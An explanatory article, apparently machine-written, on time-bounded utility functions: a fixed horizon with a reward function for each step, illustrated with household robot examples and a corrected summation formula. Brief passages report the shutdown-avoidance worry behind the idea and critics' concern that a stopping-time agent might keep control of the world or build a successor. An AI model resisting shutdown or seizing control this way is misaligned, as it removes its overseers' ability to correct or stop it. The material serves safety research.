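# Time-bounded utility functions: a fixed horizon and a reward function for each step

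## Rewards, utility functions and horizons

A time-bounded utility function scores what an agent (anything that selects actions, such as a robot or a program) does over a limited stretch of time. It is a pair (τ, R), where τ is a whole number of steps, called the horizon, and R supplies a separate reward function R(t) for each step t from 0 to τ − 1. Whatever happens at step τ or later adds nothing to the score. Most of the theory of artificial agents instead assumes that the future has no end and that one reward function applies throughout.

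### A robot on an errand

Suppose a robot carries a pot of coffee around a flat with two rooms, a kitchen and an office. Its task is to pour coffee for a visitor in the office. At each time step, the robot is in a *state*, meaning the facts that matter for what comes next, and takes an *action*. Here the state is just the room the robot is in, and the action is either to stay there or to cross to the other room.

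A *history* is the sequence of state and action pairs that results. If the robot starts in the kitchen, crosses, and then stays put for three steps, the history h is

(kitchen, cross), (office, stay), (office, stay), (office, stay).

The notation h(t) picks out one pair from the sequence, counting from zero, so h(0) is (kitchen, cross).

A *policy* is a rule that selects actions. "Cross if in the kitchen, stay if in the office" is a policy, and it produces the history above. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines a policy as a function of everything that has happened so far, so a policy can also be a rule such as "stay until you have poured three cups, then leave".

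The standard mathematical model for all this is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step and, for every state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. The description of the state must therefore include anything from the past that still affects what happens next. If the robot had to fill its pot in the kitchen first, "in the office" would no longer be enough, because a robot with a full pot has different prospects from one with an empty pot. The state would have to include both the room and whether the pot was full.

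In the example the door always opens, so the policy and the starting room determine the whole history. If the door stuck one time in ten, the same policy could produce many histories, and we would compare policies by their expected score, which is the average score over histories, weighted by probability.

A *reward function* R gives a number to a single state and action. For the errand, let R(office, stay) = 1, since that is when the robot pours, and let R be 0 for every other pair. A *utility function* gives a number to a whole history. The usual way to build a utility function from a reward function involves choices that are easy to overlook.

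### The discounted default

The usual choice is

U(h) = Σ γ^t R(h(t)), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, and so on without end.

Each step's reward is multiplied by γ^t before being added to the total, where t is the step number and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a cup poured now counts 1, one poured a step later counts 0.9, and one poured two steps later counts 0.81. The reward is *stationary*, meaning the same function R applies at every step. The step number appears in the formula only as the exponent of γ, so a cup poured at step 3,000 earns the same reward before discounting as one poured at step 3. The history here has no last step, unlike the four-step history above.

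If the robot starts in the office and stays there forever, it earns 1 at every step, and the total is S = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … The terms after the first are the same series multiplied by 0.9, so S = 1 + 0.9S, which gives 0.1S = 1 and S = 10. For any discount factor γ below 1, the same argument gives S = 1/(1 − γ). A robot that starts in the kitchen earns nothing at step 0 and then earns the same rewards one step later, so its total is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

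| Steps counted, from step 0 | Discounted total for a reward of 1 per step |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3.439 |
| 10 | 6.513 |
| 44 | 9.903 |
| without end | 10 |

With γ = 0.9, the first ten steps supply about two thirds of the total, but the weight never reaches zero. How much the far future counts depends heavily on γ. With γ = 0.9, everything after the first hundred steps contributes less than 0.0003 of the total of 10. With γ = 0.999, the total is 1,000, and about 905 of it comes after the first hundred steps.

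The main attraction of this setup is mathematical. An unending sum of rewards may well be infinite, and one cannot rank policies that all score infinity. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that discounting makes the sum converge whenever the rewards are bounded. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* adds that the discounted model is easier to handle mathematically than one with a finite horizon. Discounting by a constant factor per step is also special because it keeps plans consistent over time. The form is common enough that Everitt and colleagues simply assume it, as does *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020).

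The discount factor γ is an assumption about what the agent is for. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that it is part of the objective and is separate from the time between the robot's readings. If a step lasts one second and γ = 0.9, the reward for pouring a cup ten seconds from now has a weight of about 0.35. If an engineer shortens the step to half a second and leaves γ alone, the same reward is twenty steps away and its weight falls to about 0.12. The robot now favors earlier rewards more strongly, though nobody meant to change its goal.

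The default also rules out some goals. *Utility versus Reward function*, a forum post on when the two notions coincide, describes a utility function for an agent with two available actions. The agent gets full utility if it takes one particular action forever, and none if it ever takes the other. No discounted sum of bounded rewards can match that. Everitt and colleagues explain why in more general terms. Under discounting, the effect that events after a given step can have on the total shrinks towards zero as the step gets later, whereas in this example taking the other action once loses all the utility, even at step one million.

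### Putting an end to the sum

With a finite horizon, the sum stops after a fixed number of steps. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) observes that no discount factor is therefore needed to keep it finite. Leaving the factor out also avoids what the paper calls discounting bias, the systematic tilt towards early rewards. One may still use a discount factor if early reward does matter more. Over four steps, the history that starts in the kitchen scores 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 without discounting and 2.439 with γ = 0.9.

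The choice between the two models can change which action is best. In an example from the 1996 survey, one action is best with a finite horizon of 1,000 steps, and another is best with an unlimited future and γ = 0.2. This is unsurprising, because at that γ a reward five steps away keeps only 0.00032 of its value.

"Finite horizon" can mean more than one thing. *Agent Design Space*, a textbook section on how agents differ, distinguishes a finite-horizon planner, which looks ahead a fixed number of stages, from an indefinite-horizon planner, which looks ahead a finite number of stages that isn't set in advance. A doctor with time for one test and then one treatment has two stages to plan for. A robot that must reach a location may not know how many steps the trip will take, and its plan ends when it arrives. The horizon τ is set in advance, like the doctor's, and reaching a goal early does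 not change it.

It is also ambiguous where the counting starts. The survey's section on *Models of Optimal Behavior* describes an agent that optimises its expected reward for the next h steps and ignores the rest. If the agent repeats this at every step, it always has h steps ahead of it, which the survey calls receding-horizon control. A time-bounded utility function instead has a fixed horizon, counted from step 0. With τ = 4, a robot in the kitchen at step 3 has one rewarded step left and can't pour anything, while a robot in the kitchen at step 0 has time to pour three cups.

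*Utility versus Reward function* proves that if an agent knows how many actions it will take, every reward function has a matching utility function, and vice versa, such that maximising either leads to the same policies. The proof assumes that the agent computes its probabilities perfectly. It also allows reward functions to depend on the entire past, whereas the R(t) in a time-bounded utility function depends only on the current state and action. If the state describes only the room, R(t) can't express a goal such as "pour at least two cups within four steps", because the value of pouring a cup depends on whether one was poured earlier. Adding a count of cups to the state fixes this. The pair (τ, R) is therefore less general than an arbitrary utility function over short histories, but a richer description of the state can remove the restriction.

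### Where the definition comes from

David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes under the name davidad, set out the definition on 9 December 2022 in *You can still fetch the coffee today if you're dead tomorrow*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The title is a reply to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, meaning that a machine with almost any task has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Dalrymple argued that a utility function need not have the default form used in much of the formal work on that worry, a stationary reward with exponential discounting over an infinite future. Dalrymple presumed that the idea was already known and thought that it should be better known.

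The disclaimer seems right. *Asymptotics of Reinforcement Learning with Neural Networks* (2019), a mathematical paper about how learning algorithms behave in the limit, has a section with a fixed horizon J and rewards r(j, x, a), where j is the step, x the state and a the action. It includes a discount factor, which is optional here, but the other components are the same.

### Three terms that sound alike

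A *bounded utility function* limits value but not time. *Utility versus Reward function* uses "bounded" in the ordinary mathematical sense that all the function's values lie between a fixed floor and ceiling. *The Doubling Box*, a thought experiment about a box that is worth more the longer its owner waits to open it, includes a version with utility bounded at 10. The box is worth 5 on the first day, 7.5 on the second and 8.75 on the third, and every further day halves the remaining gap to 10. Because there is no deadline, waiting one more day is always better. People usually use such ceilings to deal with very large stakes. In the *Lifespan Dilemma*, for instance, someone accepts a long chain of offers, each of which trades a tiny extra risk of death for a vastly longer life, and a bounded utility function is one way to refuse the chain.

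The discounted default is itself bounded in this sense if its rewards are. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no history can score below 0 or above 10, and still every step of an infinite future counts. The reverse combination is possible too. Take a horizon of a single step and a reward equal to the number of litres in the pot, with no limit on the size of the pot. The resulting function is time-bounded, and there is no ceiling on its values. (With finitely many states and actions this cannot happen, because a finite sum of finitely many possible rewards always has a maximum.)

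*Time-bounded computation* limits how long an agent may think before it acts. A robot with a twentieth of a second to select each action may still have a utility function over an infinite future. Conversely, a planner could spend a week working out the best four steps for the coffee robot. The related phrase "bounded-rational" is also easy to mistake for a limit on the horizon. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* uses it for agents that fall short of ideal decision-making, and gives them a utility function over complete, infinite histories.

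Finally, reports on AI progress also use the term *time horizon*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses it for the length of task that a system can complete with a given reliability, often half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. This figure measures the system's ability and comes from running it on many tasks. In a time-bounded utility function, the designer chooses τ, and can give a highly capable system a τ of four steps.

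## Writing down the horizon and the reward for each step

Dalrymple's post writes the pair (τ, R) on one line, as a *dependent tuple*

(τ : ℕ, R : ℕ<τ → (S × A) → ℝ).

A colon here means "belongs to". ℕ is the set of natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and ℕ<τ is the set {0, …, τ − 1}. S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and ℝ is the set of real numbers. The arrows group to the right, so R takes a step number and returns a reward function. For example, R(2) is the reward function for step 2, and R(2)(s, a) is a number.

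The word "dependent" comes from the theory of programming languages. *Sequential Decision Problems, Dependent Types and Generic Solutions* (Botta, Jansson and colleagues, 2017) describes dependent types as types that may depend on values. In most languages, "list of numbers" is a type, whatever the length of the list. In a dependently typed language, "list of exactly four numbers" can also be a type, and the compiler rejects a program that supplies only three. Similarly, the value of τ in the tuple fixes the domain of R. If τ is 4, R must supply a reward function for each of steps 0, 1, 2 and 3, and for no others.

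Without the dependence, someone could write τ = 4 and supply only three reward functions. Or they could supply one for every natural number, and then two tuples that differed only in their reward function for step 7 would count as distinct, although nothing at step 7 can affect the score.

A function on {0, …, τ − 1} is a list with τ entries, so a time-bounded utility function is a finite list of reward functions whose length is the horizon. If τ = 0, the list is empty and every history scores 0. Joining the empty list to another list changes nothing, which makes it useful in the same way that zero is useful in addition.

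A reward function that is zero everywhere still counts towards the length of the list. Suppose we add a fifth reward function to a list of four, and it gives 0 to every state and action. Every history scores the same as before, but the horizon is now 5, so a task joined on afterwards would begin one step later.

### Two rooms and four steps

The coffee errand used the same reward at every step, but in the example used from here on, the reward changes from step to step. A robot moves between two rooms, so the states are Hall and Kitchen. The actions are *stay* and *move*, and moves always succeed. The horizon is τ = 4. The robot earns 1 for each step it stays in the Hall, where it watches the front door. A pan of soup is ready at step 3, and the robot earns 5 if it stays in the Kitchen at that step to take the pan off the heat. Everything else earns 0.

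| | (Hall, stay) | (Hall, move) | (Kitchen, stay) | (Kitchen, move) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R(0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R(1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R(2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R(3) | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

These sixteen numbers, one for each combination of step, state and action, are the complete specification. R(0), R(1) and R(2) are the same function, and R(3) differs from them in one entry.

The state in each pair is the room in which the robot begins the step. A robot that leaves the Hall at step 3 therefore gets nothing for the soup, because it reaches the Kitchen after the last entry in the list. It has to leave by step 2 to earn that reward. The history (Hall, stay), (Hall, stay), (Hall, move), (Kitchen, stay) earns 1 + 1 + 0 + 5 = 7, while staying in the Hall throughout earns 4.

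### What a step is, and what earns the reward

The definition doesn't specify how long a step lasts. Botta and colleagues use "time" to mean the number of a decision, and include physical time in the state if it matters. τ = 4 then limits the robot to four decisions, which could take anywhere from four to twelve minutes if crossing between rooms takes three minutes and staying takes one. A designer can instead make every step one minute long, so that the horizon is a limit in minutes, as most people would expect of a time limit. But this makes the problem larger, because it needs extra states for a robot that is partway between the rooms.

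Changing the step length means rewriting the list. If a step shrinks from one minute to half a minute, τ must become 8 and the reward for the Hall must become 0.5 per step. Someone also has to decide whether to put the reward of 5 for the soup on step 6, on step 7, or half on each. If the engineer leaves the list unchanged, the task ends after two minutes.

The reward can also depend on the next state. R(t)(s, a) then becomes R(t)(s, a, s′), where s′ is the state the action leads to. *On the Correctness of Monadic Backward Induction* (Brede and Botta, 2020) uses this longer form and notes that it is unnecessary when the current state and action determine the next state. This is true of the robot's two rooms. The longer form is useful when outcomes are uncertain.

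Suppose the Kitchen door sticks one time in ten and the designer wants to give a reward of 5 for arriving. If the reward can depend only on (s, a), the designer can instead give 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for the attempt. Every policy's expected score stays the same, but a history in which the door stuck still receives 4.5. The reward now also depends on how often the door sticks, so anyone who repairs the door has to edit the reward too.

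Averaging also requires probabilities, which may be missing. In a toy climate problem that Brede and Botta use, the world is in a good or a bad state and the decision maker selects low or high emissions. Low emissions earn 3 if the next state is good and 1 if it is bad, while high emissions earn 2 and 0 respectively. High emissions in the good state may tip the world into the bad one. The problem includes no probabilities, and policies are judged by their worst case. The reward therefore can't be averaged over the possible next states, so it has to depend on which one occurs.

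The longer form makes histories harder to join, as Dalrymple's post notes in a footnote. A list of n state and action pairs can follow any other such list. But when rewards depend on s′, a history is a path with a starting state and a final state, and two paths join only if the second starts where the first ends. The shorter form is better for the robot, because its moves always succeed.

### How the reward changes over time

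The simplest list repeats one reward function τ times, so the designer chooses only that function and τ. This suits work that is worth doing at every step, such as watching a door.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) formally defines several kinds of time pressure. With a *fixed deadline*, finishing a task at any time up to the deadline is worth the same, and nothing done afterwards affects the utility. Suppose the robot must deliver a letter within four steps, and delivery is worth 5. All four reward functions then give a reward of 5 for delivering a letter that is still undelivered. The state has to record whether the robot has delivered it, or the robot could receive the reward again at every step. The four functions are identical, so the deadline appears only in τ.

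Russell and Subramanian also define a *fixed time cost*, where each step of delay subtracts a constant c. With c = 1, the reward for delivery is 5, 4, 3 and 2 at steps 0 to 3. They remark that, strictly speaking, no real task has this form, because utilities have a finite range and a constant cost cannot accumulate forever. A finite horizon avoids this problem because the cost stops accumulating at the last step.

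Their third definition is a *stochastic deadline*, whose time the agent knows only as a probability distribution. Suppose the letter's deadline is equally likely to fall at step 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the robot gets no warning. Delivery at step 0 is certain to be in time, and the chance falls to 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 at the later steps. Rewards of 5, 3.75, 2.5 and 1.25 therefore give each delivery its correct expected value. Some distributions need an infinite list of rewards. If the deadline passes with probability 0.1 after each step, and there is no last step, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which is the discounted default again.

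A designer who wants the value to decline gradually needs numbers for the decline. Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, describe Protos, a program for urgent medical decisions in which a treatment's utility depends on how long after the onset of the emergency it starts. To find the value at a given delay, they asked a decision maker to compare treatment after that delay with a gamble that brings instant, painless death with probability p and otherwise lets life continue as if the emergency had never happened. The p at which the person has no preference measures how bad the delayed treatment is.

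Horvitz and Rutledge then fitted two kinds of curve to the answers. One falls in a straight line until it reaches zero, and the other shrinks by a constant proportion per unit of time. The straight line has a natural horizon at the point where it reaches zero. For example, a treatment worth 5 that loses 1 per step is worth nothing from step 5 onwards, so τ = 5 captures all of its value. The proportional curve never reaches zero, so any finite τ leaves out some of the value. The rate of decline also affected how long Protos computed. In a case of possible respiratory failure, it computed for 20 seconds before recommending against a dangerous treatment. With a slower decline, it computed for 40 seconds and made the same recommendation.

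Russell and Subramanian call the opposite of a deadline a starter's pistol, where acting too early earns nothing. In a list of reward functions, it is a run of zeros at the beginning. The soup example has both a starter's pistol and a deadline, because its reward starts at step 3 and the horizon ends immediately afterwards.

A proposal for restraining powerful AI systems also uses the value of the world at a single time, but lets the agent choose that time. The designer supplies a bounded function U of the state of the world and a penalty rate λ above zero. The agent chooses its behaviour and a time T together to maximise U(T) − λT, where U(T) is the value of the world at time T. If U lies between 0 and 5 and λ = 0.5, the agent never has a reason to go past T = 10, because it would then score less than 0, while stopping immediately scores at least 0. In general, the limit is the range of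 U divided by λ.

The argument for leaving T open is that designers rarely know when more effort will stop being worthwhile. With a fixed horizon they have to guess, but if T is open, the agent stops when the expected improvement falls below the penalty. The proposal can still be written as a time-bounded utility function by setting τ = 11, adding an action *finish*, and defining R(t)(s, finish) = U(s) − 0.5t, with a marker in the state so that the agent gets this reward only once.

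Critics of the proposal asked how anyone would set λ safely, and pointed out that the agent still searches for the best combination of plan and stopping time. One critic also objected that valuing a future state of the world gives the agent a reason to keep control of the world until then, for instance by building a successor and switching itself off early, and suggested rewarding past achievements instead. The proposal's author also worried that an agent unsure whether T had passed would carry on as if it had not. The suggested remedy was to add the probability that the agent is off at T, where "off" means that a person at time 0, shown the world at T, would agree that the agent and all its successors had stopped. The agent's objective then depends on human judgement, which is much harder to specify than a number of steps.

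### Paying for the final state

Textbooks in operations research, the mathematical study of planning and scheduling, usually write a finite-horizon problem with rewards r_t(s, a) for steps 0 to N − 1 and a *terminal reward* r_N(s) for the final state. Some problems have only a terminal reward. For example, a gambler with $2 and four bets who wants the best chance of finishing with at least $6 cares only about the money left after the fourth bet.

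Dalrymple's definition has no separate place for a terminal reward, but a designer can easily include one in two ways. Suppose the robot should receive an extra 2 for being in the Hall after its four steps. The designer can lengthen the list to τ = 5 and have R(4) give 2 in the Hall whatever the action. Or the designer can keep τ = 4 and add the 2 to the entries of R(3) that lead to the Hall. Then (Hall, stay) gives 3 and (Kitchen, move) gives 2, while (Kitchen, stay) still gives 5.

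Lengthening the list is usually cleaner because it keeps the reward separate from the rules about which action leads where. If moves sometimes failed, the shorter version would need averages or rewards on (s, a, s′). The drawback of the longer list is that it adds a final action that doesn't affect the score, which makes the horizon one greater than the number of real decisions. For the gambler, the longer list has four functions that are zero everywhere, followed by one that gives a reward of 1 for holding at least $6, so the expected score equals the probability of success.

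### How long the horizon should be

With τ = 3, the robot's list no longer includes R(3), so the soup doesn't affect its utility. The horizon has to be long enough to include whatever the designer wants done. Its exact length may not be known in advance. Brede and Botta observe that this is true of tic-tac-toe, where the number of decisions is bounded but unknown. A designer can set τ to the largest possible number of decisions, which is five for the player who moves first in tic-tac-toe, and add a "game over" state that gives zero reward.

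In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, a program has three procedures for selecting an action, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to run. With a fixed deadline, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. A later deadline never makes the result worse here, and moving it from 5 seconds to 7 raises the quality from 0.5 to 0.7.

In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study an agent that has a budget and maximises its expected total reward over T steps. Each reward adds to the budget or subtracts from it, the budget cannot go below zero, and the episode ends when it reaches zero. An agent with a budget of 10 can therefore lose at most 10, however bad the outcome is for somebody else.

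One of their examples is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's patience. It can ask for more detail, which earns 1 for certain. It can give a moderate answer, which earns 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, or an extremely detailed answer, which earns 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise. The averages are 1, 7 and 4.5, so the moderate answer is best on average. But with one step left and a budget of 10, both possible losses count as only 10. The averages become 1, 8 and 9, so the assistant chooses the extremely detailed answer, even though the user could lose 100.

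Over a long horizon, an agent that loses its budget also loses all the later rewards, so caution is worthwhile. In the policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed for the assistant, the agent stops choosing the risky action somewhere between T = 100 and T = 200. In their theorems, likewise, an agent with a low budget prefers risk when little time is left and safety when a lot is left. With a large enough budget, the agent takes the action with the highest average reward.

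The reversal is easy to check in a smaller game. A player starts with $1. A silver coin always pays $1, and a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability.

- With three rounds, starting with gold gives an expected final sum of $6.875, against $6.50 for starting with silver. Half the time the gold coin ends the game at once, but that costs only the single dollar.
- With ten rounds, silver every time ends with $11. Gold first, then silver, ends with $20 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $10. No other plan that starts with gold does better, so silver is the right first choice.

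The reward is the change in the budget, and its function is the same at every step. The list of reward functions therefore contains the same entry three times in one version of the game and ten times in the other. The best first action differs between the two versions, even though the agent's attitude to risk is the same.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested five language models of the time on the coin game. With ten rounds, all five picked silver. With three rounds and time to think at length, the three models trained to reason step by step picked gold, while the other two picked silver. When told to answer quickly, the reasoning models picked silver too. They present this as a qualitative check without statistical weight, so it shows only that some models could find the risky answer when they worked through the problem.

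The effect occurs only because losses are capped. If the player had to pay every debt and could keep playing, the gold coin would be worth 0 on average and the silver coin 1, at any horizon. But limited losses are common when an agent acts for somebody else. A designer who shortens τ as a precaution should check whether losses near the end fall outside the agent's score. Raising the penalty for the disastrous answer from 100 to 1,000 would not help, since an agent with a budget of 10 still loses only 10. In the example, raising the reward for the neutral outcome does help, because only asking for more detail can produce that outcome.

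### What the older notations leave outside

Apart from the terminal reward, the operations-research notation differs from Dalrymple's mainly in where it puts the number of steps.

Brede and Botta write everything as a computer program. Their reward function accepts any natural number as the step, and the user gives the solver the number of decisions separately, along with the starting step. The same reward specification can therefore work for three decisions or three hundred. The user must also supply a reference value for making no decisions, which need not be zero. Under Dalrymple's definition, the specifications for three steps and three hundred steps are different objects, and the empty list always scores zero because there is nothing to add up.

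The program is also more general because the available states and actions may differ from step to step. In a scheduling example, a machine must perform four operations in a permitted order. The state is the sequence of operations completed so far, so every state at step 2 is a sequence of two operations. Dalrymple's S and A are the same at every step, so S would have to contain sequences of every length, including many that cannot occur at a given step.

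Russell and Subramanian define utility on complete histories of states, and a deadline is a property that such a utility function may have. They note that deadlines are mainly constraints on the utility function, although one might expect them to belong to the description of the environment. Dalrymple's definition also places the deadline in the utility function. Russell and Subramanian's version covers goals that no sum of step-by-step rewards can express without extra information in the state. However, finding out whether a given utility function has a deadline requires comparing its values across many possible sequences of actions.

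A time-bounded utility function includes the horizon τ along with the rewards, which is the main change from the older definition. The change in notation is modest, but with it one can join two tasks without separately recording where the first one ends.

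## Scoring a history that begins partway through

All the histories scored so far began at step 0. But someone may switch the robot on at step 2, or we may want to know how much the rest of a run is worth once part of it is over. Dalrymple's post therefore scores a history h together with a *start offset* t0, which is the reading of the clock when h begins. (The *clock* counts the steps since step 0.) The post defines the score as

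U(t0, h) = Σ R(t0 + t)(h(t)), summed over t = 0, 1, …, τ.

The upper limit is too high, but the formula is otherwise sound. The index t counts positions from the start of the history, so h(0) is the first pair regardless of when the history begins. The time step at position t is t0 + t, which determines the reward function.

In the example with two rooms and τ = 4, the robot earns 1 for each step it stays in the Hall and 5 for staying in the Kitchen at step 3. If the history (Hall, move), (Kitchen, stay) begins at t0 = 0, it scores R(0)(Hall, move) + R(1)(Kitchen, stay) = 0 + 0 = 0. If it begins at t0 = 2, it scores R(2)(Hall, move) + R(3)(Kitchen, stay) = 0 + 5 = 5, because the robot now stays in the Kitchen at step 3.

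| Start offset t0 | (Hall, move), (Kitchen, stay) | (Hall, stay), (Hall, stay) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

From t0 = 3, a robot going to the Kitchen spends the last rewarded step crossing between the rooms and gets nothing. From t0 = 4 or later, every history scores 0, however long it is. Staying in the Hall is better from t0 = 0, 1 and 3, and going to the Kitchen is better from t0 = 2, so which history is better depends on when it starts.

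Many papers can leave the offset out. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) uses a reward function that doesn't depend on time, and notes that starting at step 0 therefore loses no generality. With a fixed horizon, a reward function like that isn't enough to justify leaving the offset out. Two steps in the Hall earn the same reward per step at every offset in the table, but from t0 = 3 only one of them comes before the horizon.

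### One term too many

With τ = 4 and t0 = 0, the sum as printed has five terms, and the last is R(4)(h(4)), but the reward family (the list of reward functions) ends at R(3). With t0 = 2, the terms use R(2) to R(6), and R(4), R(5) and R(6) are missing. In general, for any t0 up to τ, t0 + 1 of the terms have no reward function. The history can also be too short for the sum. For example, a history with two pairs has no h(2).

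The printed limit seems to mix two ways of numbering steps. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, number the steps of a finite-horizon problem from 1 to H, so a sum over them has H terms. Edsger Dijkstra's 1982 note *Why numbering should start at zero* recommends numbering a list of length N by 0 ≤ i < N, which gives N terms. A sum from 0 to τ starts at zero, as in Dijkstra's numbering, but includes its upper limit, as in the numbering from 1 to H, so it has τ + 1 terms.

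There are two easy repairs. Let n be the number of pairs in h.

- *Shorten the sum.* Stop at t = τ − t0 − 1, or at t = n − 1 if the history ends sooner. If t0 is τ or more, there are no terms and the score is 0.
- *Pad the rewards.* Define R(t) to be zero for every state and action whenever t ≥ τ, and sum over the whole history, from t = 0 to t = n − 1.

The padded and shortened sums always give the same score. Any term with t > τ − t0 − 1 has a clock reading t0 + t of at least τ, so padding makes it zero and shortening leaves it out. The earlier terms are identical. For the history (Hall, move), (Kitchen, stay) from t0 = 3, the shortened sum is R(3)(Hall, move) = 0, and the padded sum is R(3)(Hall, move) + R(4)(Kitchen, stay) = 0 + 0.

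Padding is used only to calculate the score. The horizon is still τ, and a task appended afterwards still begins at step τ.

The rest of the post supports this correction. When Dalrymple joins two tasks, the second task's first reward function applies at step τ of the first task, so the first task can't also have a reward there. Chen and colleagues likewise set the value of continuing to zero at step H + 1, just after their last rewarded step.

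The extra term in the post's formula does not seem to be a terminal reward, because it would need an action as well as a state, and there would be several such terms for later starts. The final time can contribute a terminal cost, which in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) is the cost still to come at the final time T. But a terminal cost, like the terminal rewards described earlier, depends only on the final state, as it does in *Engineering and Economic Analysis for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure* (2018).

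The mistake is harmless to a reader who sees what Dalrymple meant, but could cause a bug in a program. Suppose a programmer gets an error for the missing R(4) and fixes it by copying R(3). The robot can now stay in the Hall for steps 0 and 1, cross at step 2, and stay in the Kitchen for steps 3 and 4. It scores 1 + 1 + 0 + 5 + 5 = 12 because it collects the reward for the same pan of soup twice.

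### Numbering the history

Before defining time-bounded utility functions, the post gives a formula for rewards that may continue forever:

U(t0, h) = Σ R(t)(h(t)), summed over t = t0, t0 + 1, t0 + 2, and so on without end.

Here t is the clock reading, and the formula also uses it to index the history, so h(2) is what the robot did when the clock read 2. In the time-bounded formula, h(2) is the third pair in the history, regardless of the clock reading.

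The difference affects the score. Take the four-step history

(Hall, stay), (Hall, stay), (Hall, move), (Kitchen, stay),

which scores 7 from t0 = 0. With numbering by the clock, U(2, h) uses the pairs h(2) and h(3), which are the last two, and equals 0 + 5 = 5. With numbering from the history's own beginning, U(2, h) treats the whole history as starting at step 2. It uses the first two pairs, equals 1 + 1 = 2, and gives nothing for the two pairs after the horizon.

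Both numbers are useful. The 5 is the reward remaining in a run that began at step 0, and the 2 is what the same behaviour would earn in a run that began at step 2. Chen and colleagues number the steps of a whole episode with a single counter, so their value from step h covers the rewards from step h to step H. This is convenient when the record is always complete.

But we can't combine the two conventions. If we number the short history (Hall, move), (Kitchen, stay) from zero and then use the infinite-sum formula with t0 = 2, the first pair we need is h(2), which doesn't exist. To put the infinite sum into the same convention as the time-bounded one, we write each term as R(t0 + t)(h(t)) and start t at 0. Numbering each history from its own beginning makes histories easier to join, because we can put one after any other without renumbering it.

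### Splitting a history in two

The symbol ▷ stands for *concatenation*, or joining end to end. If h1 and h2 are histories, h1 ▷ h2 is the history in which the robot does everything in h1 and then everything in h2. The *splitting law* is

U(t0, h1 ▷ h2) = U(t0, h1) + U(t0 + length(h1), h2).

We can score h1 and h2 separately and add the results, as long as the clock has advanced by the length of h1 when h2 begins.

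To prove it, pad the rewards with zeros and let n1 and n2 be the lengths of h1 and h2. Write g for the joined history. Its pairs are g(t) = h1(t) for 0 ≤ t < n1, and g(t) = h2(t − n1) for n1 ≤ t < n1 + n2. The score of g is therefore the sum of

- R(t0 + t)(h1(t)) over 0 ≤ t < n1, which is U(t0, h1) by definition, and
- R(t0 + t)(h2(t − n1)) over n1 ≤ t < n1 + n2.

Let k = t − n1 in the terms from h2. The terms become R(t0 + n1 + k)(h2(k)) for 0 ≤ k < n2, and their sum is U(t0 + n1, h2), which completes the proof.

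Each range includes its lower bound and excludes its upper bound, so the two ranges meet at n1 with no gap or overlap. *Why numbering should start at zero* points out this advantage of ranges that include exactly one of their bounds. Padding is also more convenient here than shortening the sum, which would require separate cases in the proof for a horizon that falls inside h1, inside h2, or after both.

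For the four-step history above, let h1 be the first two steps, both in the Hall, and let h2 be (Hall, move), (Kitchen, stay). Then U(0, h1) = 2 and U(2, h2) = 5, for a total of 7. If we mistakenly scored h2 from step 0 instead of step 2, we would get U(0, h2) = 0 and a total of 2. If the joined history begins at t0 = 2, then h2 begins at step 4, after the horizon, and the total is 2 + 0 = 2.

The same law holds in continuous-time control theory. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* splits the cost of a run into the cost before and after any intermediate time, and concludes that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from the state reached at that time.

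In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) start with an agent's preferences between histories, including gambles over them, and work out when those preferences must come from adding up rewards. One of their conditions is *memorylessness*, which means that the past does not affect how the agent ranks possible continuations from the present state. Together with the standard axioms for choice under risk, it implies that adding one step to the front of a history changes its score from u to r + m·u, where r is a reward and m is a positive multiplier, both of which depend on the added step. A stronger condition, *additivity*, makes every multiplier equal to 1.

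The robot's preferences aren't memoryless if the state is just the room. Suppose the robot can either go to the Kitchen or stay in the Hall for two steps. At step 0, staying is better, by 2 to 0. After two steps in the Hall, the robot is in the same room, but now going is better, by 5 to 2. The splitting law lets us ignore everything about the past except the current state and the number of steps taken to reach it.

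A better first part can make the whole history worse. Three steps in the Hall score 3 and two steps score 2, so the longer stay is better on its own. But if the robot then goes to the Kitchen, the total is 3 after the longer stay and 7 after the shorter one. This could not happen under additivity, because replacing the first part with a better one that ends in the same state would never lower the total. Shakerinava and Rayanbakhsh suggest adding information about the past to the state when preferences aren't memoryless. Here it is enough to add the clock reading, which makes "in the Hall at step 2" and "in the Hall at step 3" different states. The rewards are then additive, with every multiplier equal to 1.

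### Discounting as a special case

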